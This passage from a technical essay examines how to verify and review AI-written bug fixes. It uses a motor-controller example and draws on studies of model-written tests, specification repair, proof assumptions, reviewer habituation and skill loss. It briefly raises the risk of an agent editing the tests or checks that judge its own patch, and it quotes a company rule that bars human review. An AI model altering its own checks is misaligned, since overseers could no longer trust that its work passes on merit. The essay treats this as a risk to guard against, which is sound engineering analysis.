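*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In it, five small or older models wrote tests for programs known to be faulty. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same session as the faulty code, compared with 25% when it started a new session and saw only the task description. Giving the model both the description and the code was barely better than giving it the code alone. Nearly all the test suites ran more than 95% of the lines, so coverage would not have revealed the difference.

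Tests generated from faulty code can even require the faulty behavior. Many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current program. Given the original motor controller, such a generator could produce a test that expects the motor to stop at the fifth sample of the field log, and the correct repair would fail that test. In a study limited to faults that existing tests had missed, Charoosaei and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of the tests Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for faulty changes expected the faulty behavior, while only 2% to 5% revealed the fault.

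Formal specifications written by models have the same problem. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications from a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. Some of the specifications let wrong programs pass because they required too little or described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this.

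Model-written checks can still be useful. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents wrote specifications and proofs for three real codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. When a model-written check fails, an engineer can replay the failing input and compare the result with the requirement, so it hardly matters who wrote the check. The value of a pass, however, depends entirely on whether the check tests for the right property.

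### Repairing a faulty specification

If a model has translated the requirement into a formal specification, a team might ask the model to review its own translation. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of this self-review. Four models translated logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal languages that a solver can process, and each model then got one round of repair.

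With self-review, the model looked for mistakes in its specification and rewrote it. Self-review broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct (1,006 of 8,559). The alternative, DRAGO, used fixed rules to find mistakes. For example, it compared the number of objects in the problem statement with the number declared, and removed constraints in turn to find which ones conflicted. The model still wrote the repair, but DRAGO kept it only if it ran and the same rules then found less wrong than before. DRAGO broke 1.3% of the correct specifications (110 of 8,528).

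Self-review did so much damage largely because it nearly always reported a problem. On the logic problems, where the researchers examined the diagnoses of two Claude models, self-review flagged 91% of the correct specifications. DRAGO still flagged 43%, but its acceptance rule then rejected 95% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer. Adding that rule to self-review raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, so better diagnosis contributed more than the rule did.

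These were puzzles and planning tasks, and for most of them "correct" meant that the solver gave the right answer. Software requirements are less tidy, and a team would have to write its own rules for them. DRAGO can also miss omissions, which matters for safety. A specification that leaves something out can still run without errors, so the rules often have nothing to detect. They might detect a contradiction between the motor controller's two properties, but probably not the absence of the second one.

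### What a proof leaves open

**The specification may be wrong or incomplete.** *DafnyCert* describes a study of three formally verified distributed systems in which researchers disabled duplicate-request detection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps upper and lower case. The verifier accepted a model's specification that did not constrain the result for most inputs, and it even accepted an empty specification.

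Experts also make such mistakes. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification behind a verified cryptographic library and one in a proof. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, so this is one side's account.

**The model of the hardware may be inaccurate.** The motor controller's properties refer to the readings the program receives. If the startup code sets the wrong measuring range and the program reads 41 A as 20.5 A, both properties hold while the motor burns. A model checker that treats currents as ordinary real numbers will also never test the "not a number" value that a broken sensor can return.

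The operating system kernel seL4 has one of the most thorough proofs in existence, but its developers still take some things for granted. Their list, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that run at startup. The proof also assumes that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

Testing a proved program can find faults in the parts that the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language Lean and proved theorems about it, including that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent ran the program on 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one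 in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct, and a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

**Timing may be untested.** The motor controller's properties count samples rather than elapsed time. If the scheduler runs the code ten times less often than intended, a jammed motor draws current for ten times as long before the third sample, and both properties still hold. A model checker that treats `over_count = over_count + 1` as a single step also never explores what happens when the interrupt that clears the counter arrives halfway through. An engineer can add the interrupt and the clock to the checker's model, but only a measurement on the real device can confirm that the model's timing is right.

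### When machine checks could justify less reading

With a proof, a reader can focus on the specification and the assumptions rather than the code. seL4 describes the benefit as letting people examine a small number of specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. For the motor controller, this would save almost no time, because the two properties take about as long to read as the code. It would save much more if a model had rewritten a long module with a short requirement.

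A team could reasonably read the code of such a patch less closely if all of these conditions hold:

- An engineer wrote the properties from the requirement, or checked them against it line by line, without using the patch as a guide.
- The properties reject the old program for the reported reason, and mutation finds no faulty variant that they accept.
- The agent that wrote the patch could not change the properties, the tests or the tools' settings.
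- The patch changes only code that the properties cover.
- Somebody has confirmed the assumptions about hardware and timing by other means, such as a trial on the device.

If one condition fails, the reader can concentrate on the code left unchecked. In the zlib example, that would have meant reading the archive code before the proved compression routines. A second model's approval does not replace the missing check. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of the company's blockchain code found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

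In a regulated product, a model checker that replaces a review may need qualification, as a language model may. But the model checker's task is much easier to specify, because it must report a counterexample whenever the given property can fail.

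## Human review before a suggestion is accepted

Proofs and tests can reduce how much of a patch someone has to read, but a person still decides whether it goes into the product. Suppose an agent submits the two-line reset for the motor controller with a clear explanation and a list of passing tests. The patch is correct, but the reviewer can't tell that from the explanation, because the 42 A patch could have come with an equally clear one.

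### What the reviewer has to establish

The reviewer needs answers to five questions. The last column shows what the team might write down for the motor controller.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody reproduce the failure on the version about to change? | A saved test that fails for the reported reason | The field log stops the motor at sample 5 on the current build. |
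| Does the named cause explain the whole failure? | The cause accounts for every symptom in the report | It explains the logged trip but not a second trip in the same ticket. |
| Does the change remove that cause? | The program's state as well as its output | The counter returns to 0 after samples of 39 A and 39.8 A. |
| Do all other requirements still hold? | Tests or properties that nobody derived from the patch | A sustained 41 A or 60 A still stops the motor at sample 3. The response to an invalid reading is undecided. |
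| Does similar code have the same fault? | A search, with a list of the places searched | The overheating counter has no reset either. The team has opened a new report. |

The second trip in the ticket shows why the proposed cause has to explain everything reported. Suppose the log for that trip contains only two high samples since power-on. The missing reset can't have caused it, because the counter should have reached only 2. Perhaps the scheduler sometimes runs the code twice for one sample. A reviewer who replays only the first log would approve a correct patch for the missing reset but close the ticket with another fault unfixed.

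The search for similar code matters because the failing test does not check other counters. A model can do this search quickly, and an engineer can check each hit with a short test. If the model finds nothing, that result is only the model's judgment, so the record should list what it searched.

### Who should review, and what else to record

The engineer who ran the model should be able to explain the change and answer the five questions before asking for a review. A second engineer who knows the code and took no part in the prompting should then decide whether to accept it, because someone who has spent an hour steering a model towards a diagnosis has probably come to believe it.

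Reviewers need to know the code to catch the mistakes that remain in otherwise good patches. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google draft fixes for the compiler that prepares machine-learning programs for the company's own chips. With clear specifications and human review, the models rarely make boundary or indexing errors. They fail mainly on assumptions that maintainers have not written down. In the motor controller, for example, a maintenance module might read `over_count` as a lifetime total of high samples. The reset would break that module, and only a reviewer who knew the module existed would check it. Mierczuk and colleagues likewise call for oversight by engineers who know the codebase.

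*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and that they looked for credible validation and a clearly accountable person.

The record should include the answers to the five questions, the names of both people, the model and its settings, and the prompt. It should separate the checks a person ran from those taken from the agent's own report, and list anything nobody checked. The prompt shouldn't replace the requirement. In an experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 32 practitioners used the prompt when reviewing code, some of them as a requirement to check against. If the engineer's prompt was "stop the false trips around 40 A", the 42 A patch satisfies it, but that doesn't show that the patch meets the requirement.

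### How well people judge patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether maintainers agree with a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

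METR used the 68% to correct for noise in the verdicts. The correction was large. Without it, the models' merge rates were only a third to a half of their benchmark scores. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to failing to solve the reported problem.

The study is a harsh test of the models in some ways, because they had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect what a model saw in training, though this undermines the scores more than the maintainers' verdicts.

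The maintainers' consistency matters to a safety team as much as the models' failures do. The maintainers caught problems that the tests missed, but they also rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Many of those changes were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The study can't show how often they accepted a faulty patch, which could hurt someone, while an unnecessary rejection only wastes time.

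*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five independent verdicts on each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%). If dissent were equally likely on every patch, each reviewer would have disagreed with the majority about 9% of the time. The developers were not the projects' maintainers, so some of the dissent may reflect unfamiliar code. Generated tests, which ran patched programs and compared their behaviour, also exposed mistakes in the labels of several patches that researchers had previously accepted. A second reviewer therefore helps, but a test that finds a counterexample can correct a verdict even when several reviewers agree on it.

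### Following wrong advice

Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, ran one of the few randomised experiments on debugging itself. Volunteers had two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which the specification is part of the code. Ten could ask GPT-4o mini for help, and 15 had no AI. A proof tool showed all the volunteers whether a fix met the specification.

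The group without AI solved more of the tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. In the recordings, some participants entered what the researchers call hallucination loops, in which the model suggested a plausible fix, the proof failed, and the participant kept adjusting the fix or asking again without understanding the cause.

Half of the participants never pasted any of the model's code, and pasted code ended up in a final solution only once. The model's wrong advice still slowed participants down, because it kept them looking in the wrong place. The proof tool also protected them from accepting plausible but wrong fixes. If they had relied on only two tests, as the motor controller had, some of those fixes would probably have passed, and participants would have moved on.

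The experiment had 25 participants and used a small, old model, so it provides little evidence of how much current models help. Novice programmers did better with the model, but experienced ones did better without it. Programmers who knew Eiffel well seemed to benefit most from the model, perhaps because they could spot bad suggestions sooner.

Participants in *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled study of AI assistants, had mixed experiences too. One said the assistant gave critical clues about where to start debugging. Another said GitHub Copilot pointed to the wrong problem. A third found that the assistant overlooked a fault much like the motor controller's missing reset. A call added new data to the old instead of replacing it, so the program needed to clear the old data first.

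### Whether reviewers keep looking

Reviewers who have approved many good patches may read later ones less carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). They compared each reviewer's earliest reviews with their latest.

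| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and the approval rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

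That argument is weaker than it looks. A reviewer who asks for changes usually has to write down which ones, so more approvals would bring fewer comments even if everybody read as closely as before. Better patches would also bring fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of patch quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but no decline in the language of their reviews.

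Reviewers may be checking human-written code less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI research projects from early 2024 to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their original level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Longer changes could explain part of the decline, but a general shortage of reviewing time fits the figures better than a special trust in AI.

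Counts of reviewed changes can mislead in both directions. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But in projects with both AI and human authors, their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about 26% of human comments on the AI's changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human changes. A log entry showing that a person took part in a review is therefore poor evidence that the person judged the code.

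Labelling code as AI-written seems to attract attention. Khojah and colleagues gave 32 practitioners human-written code and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Eye tracking showed that participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages. The researchers treat finer scanning as a sign of thoroughness, but participants did not scan the labelled passages more finely. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score how many each person found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

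None of these measurements shows how many more faults a tired or trusting reviewer misses. A team can measure this for its own reviewers by occasionally submitting a patch with a known fault, such as the 42 A limit, and blocking its release. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine a sample when one person approves a long run of patches.

### The cost of understanding a patch

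A reviewer can ask a human author why a patch resets a counter at a particular point, and the author has already traced the failure. When a model writes the patch, nobody may have traced it. The reviewer then has to work out the reasoning from the failure onwards, and for a complex patch this can take as much understanding as writing one.

A simple calculation shows when that defeats the purpose. Let *W* be the hours an engineer needs to write a fix, R_h the hours to review that fix, R_m the hours to review the model's patch, and *p* the share of the model's patches that the reviewer accepts. Trying the model first costs R_m, plus W + R_h whenever the reviewer rejects its patch. On average, this saves time only if

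R_m < p · (W + R_h)

Suppose writing the fix takes four hours and reviewing a colleague's fix takes one. If the reviewer accepts half of the model's patches, the review has to take less than 2.5 hours to be worthwhile. If judging the model's patch takes the full four hours, the team breaks even only when it accepts 80% of them. (The formula assumes that the engineer's own fix always passes review. It also counts a wrongly accepted patch as time saved.)

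The argument is strongest when a patch affects many parts of the program. It is much weaker when a fault takes days to find but a single observation can confirm it. An engineer could search for a week before suspecting the counter, then replay the log and see within minutes that the counter doesn't reset.

Teams can make review easier by controlling what reaches the reviewer. Google's compiler team found that the effort of review rises faster than the complexity of the fix, so it makes its agents submit small patches, each with a minimal failing test. According to Cano and colleagues, an expert can then confirm within seconds that the bug is real, though this answers only the first of the reviewer's five questions. Cheng and colleagues report that Google's code owners also strongly prefer AI-written fixes that come with a test reproducing the bug.

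Extra AI output can add to reviewers' work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed patch. Reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers checked the patches. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches only to the person who wrote the code. A safety team can also show draft patches only to the programmer, as long as the reviewer sees the final change.

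Having a model write the review may not help people find serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had drawn their attention away from the serious problems, which is a particular concern when one serious fault outweighs many small ones.

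Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of changes, but this may be because the busiest teams are the ones that turn to AI. The developers rated two remedies as especially helpful: support from the organisation, such as time for review, and more checking by the author before submission.

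Among those asked how their work had changed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Reviewing for intent is well suited to catching the 42 A patch, which correctly implements the wrong intent, but it can easily miss a `>=` typed instead of `>`. A team that reviews this way therefore needs tests at the exact limit.

Some companies have decided against human review because of the effort it takes. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, the Linux distribution, requires human review of every change. If safety-relevant software were developed under StrongDM's rule, every unverified edit would require tool qualification.

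### Human fixes fail too

People get patches wrong too, as the faulty first fixes for Copy Fail and freenginx showed. According to flyingpenguin, the freenginx maintainers wrote their fix to replace one from Trail of Bits, and it let a client crash the server. Human fixes also often come with little evidence that they work. Cheng and colleagues found that only 39% of the fixes Google's developers wrote for null-pointer bugs in 2024 included any change to a test.

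People can also be too slow to believe a correct finding. Google's automatic compiler tests flagged a wrong result a few days before a customer hit the same fault. The fix wasn't ready in time, and the customer's evaluation metrics dropped by a factor of 100. Cano and colleagues say that compiler engineers often doubt that bugs found in unusual configurations can occur in real use. They also warn that if even 5% of alarms are false, engineers can start to ignore later alarms.

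The best comparison is between the complete human and model processes, each with its author, checks and reviewer. A model's patch with a reproducing test, a proof of the shut-off property and a careful review may well be safer than a tired engineer's patch with none of these. One advantage of the human process is that two people, the author and the reviewer, normally understand the change. If the engineer who ran the model can't explain its patch, at most the reviewer understands it.

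Some patches need more scrutiny than others. Cano and colleagues have agents test whether real workloads reach the faulty code, then send maintainers only the most severe cases. A safety team can rank patches by how much harm a mistake could do and how much of the change automated checks don't cover. Even a short patch to the shut-off condition then deserves a slow reading by a fresh reviewer. A long change to the text of a service menu may need only a quick look if it can't affect anything else.

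### What relying on a model does to debugging skill

Review depends on people who can debug, and they may not learn to do so by practicing with a model. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior developers learned Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, by writing two small features within 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

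In a trial published by Anthropic, developers completed a coding task with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned to debug by resolving them.

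Results seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Four who kept asking it to debug or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz and took 31 minutes, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so stronger developers may have asked better questions.

The trial measured learning within about an hour. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. How much they had reasoned for themselves while they had access to AI predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for help.

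Surveys can't establish whether using AI weakens or improves practitioners' skills. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share reported significant learning benefits from AI.

A simple precaution is to have engineers write down their own diagnosis of some faults before they see the model's. This keeps them in practice at debugging and gives the team a second opinion that the model could not have influenced.

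### From an accepted diagnosis to a deployed product

None of these studies tracks a model's wrong diagnosis through human acceptance into a deployed safety-relevant product. They end with a reviewer's verdict, a merged change or a quiz, so they don't show how often such a mistake reaches the field or whether one has injured anyone.

Investigators could trace a failure to a model's wrong diagnosis only if they knew that a model had proposed it. If the report on the motor controller had been closed with the note "sensor noise, sensor replaced", an investigator who later examined a tunnel fan that stopped during a fire would see an ordinary human mistake. With a full record, the investigator could see that a model suggested sensor noise, that nobody replayed the log, and which other reports the team had closed on the same model's advice.
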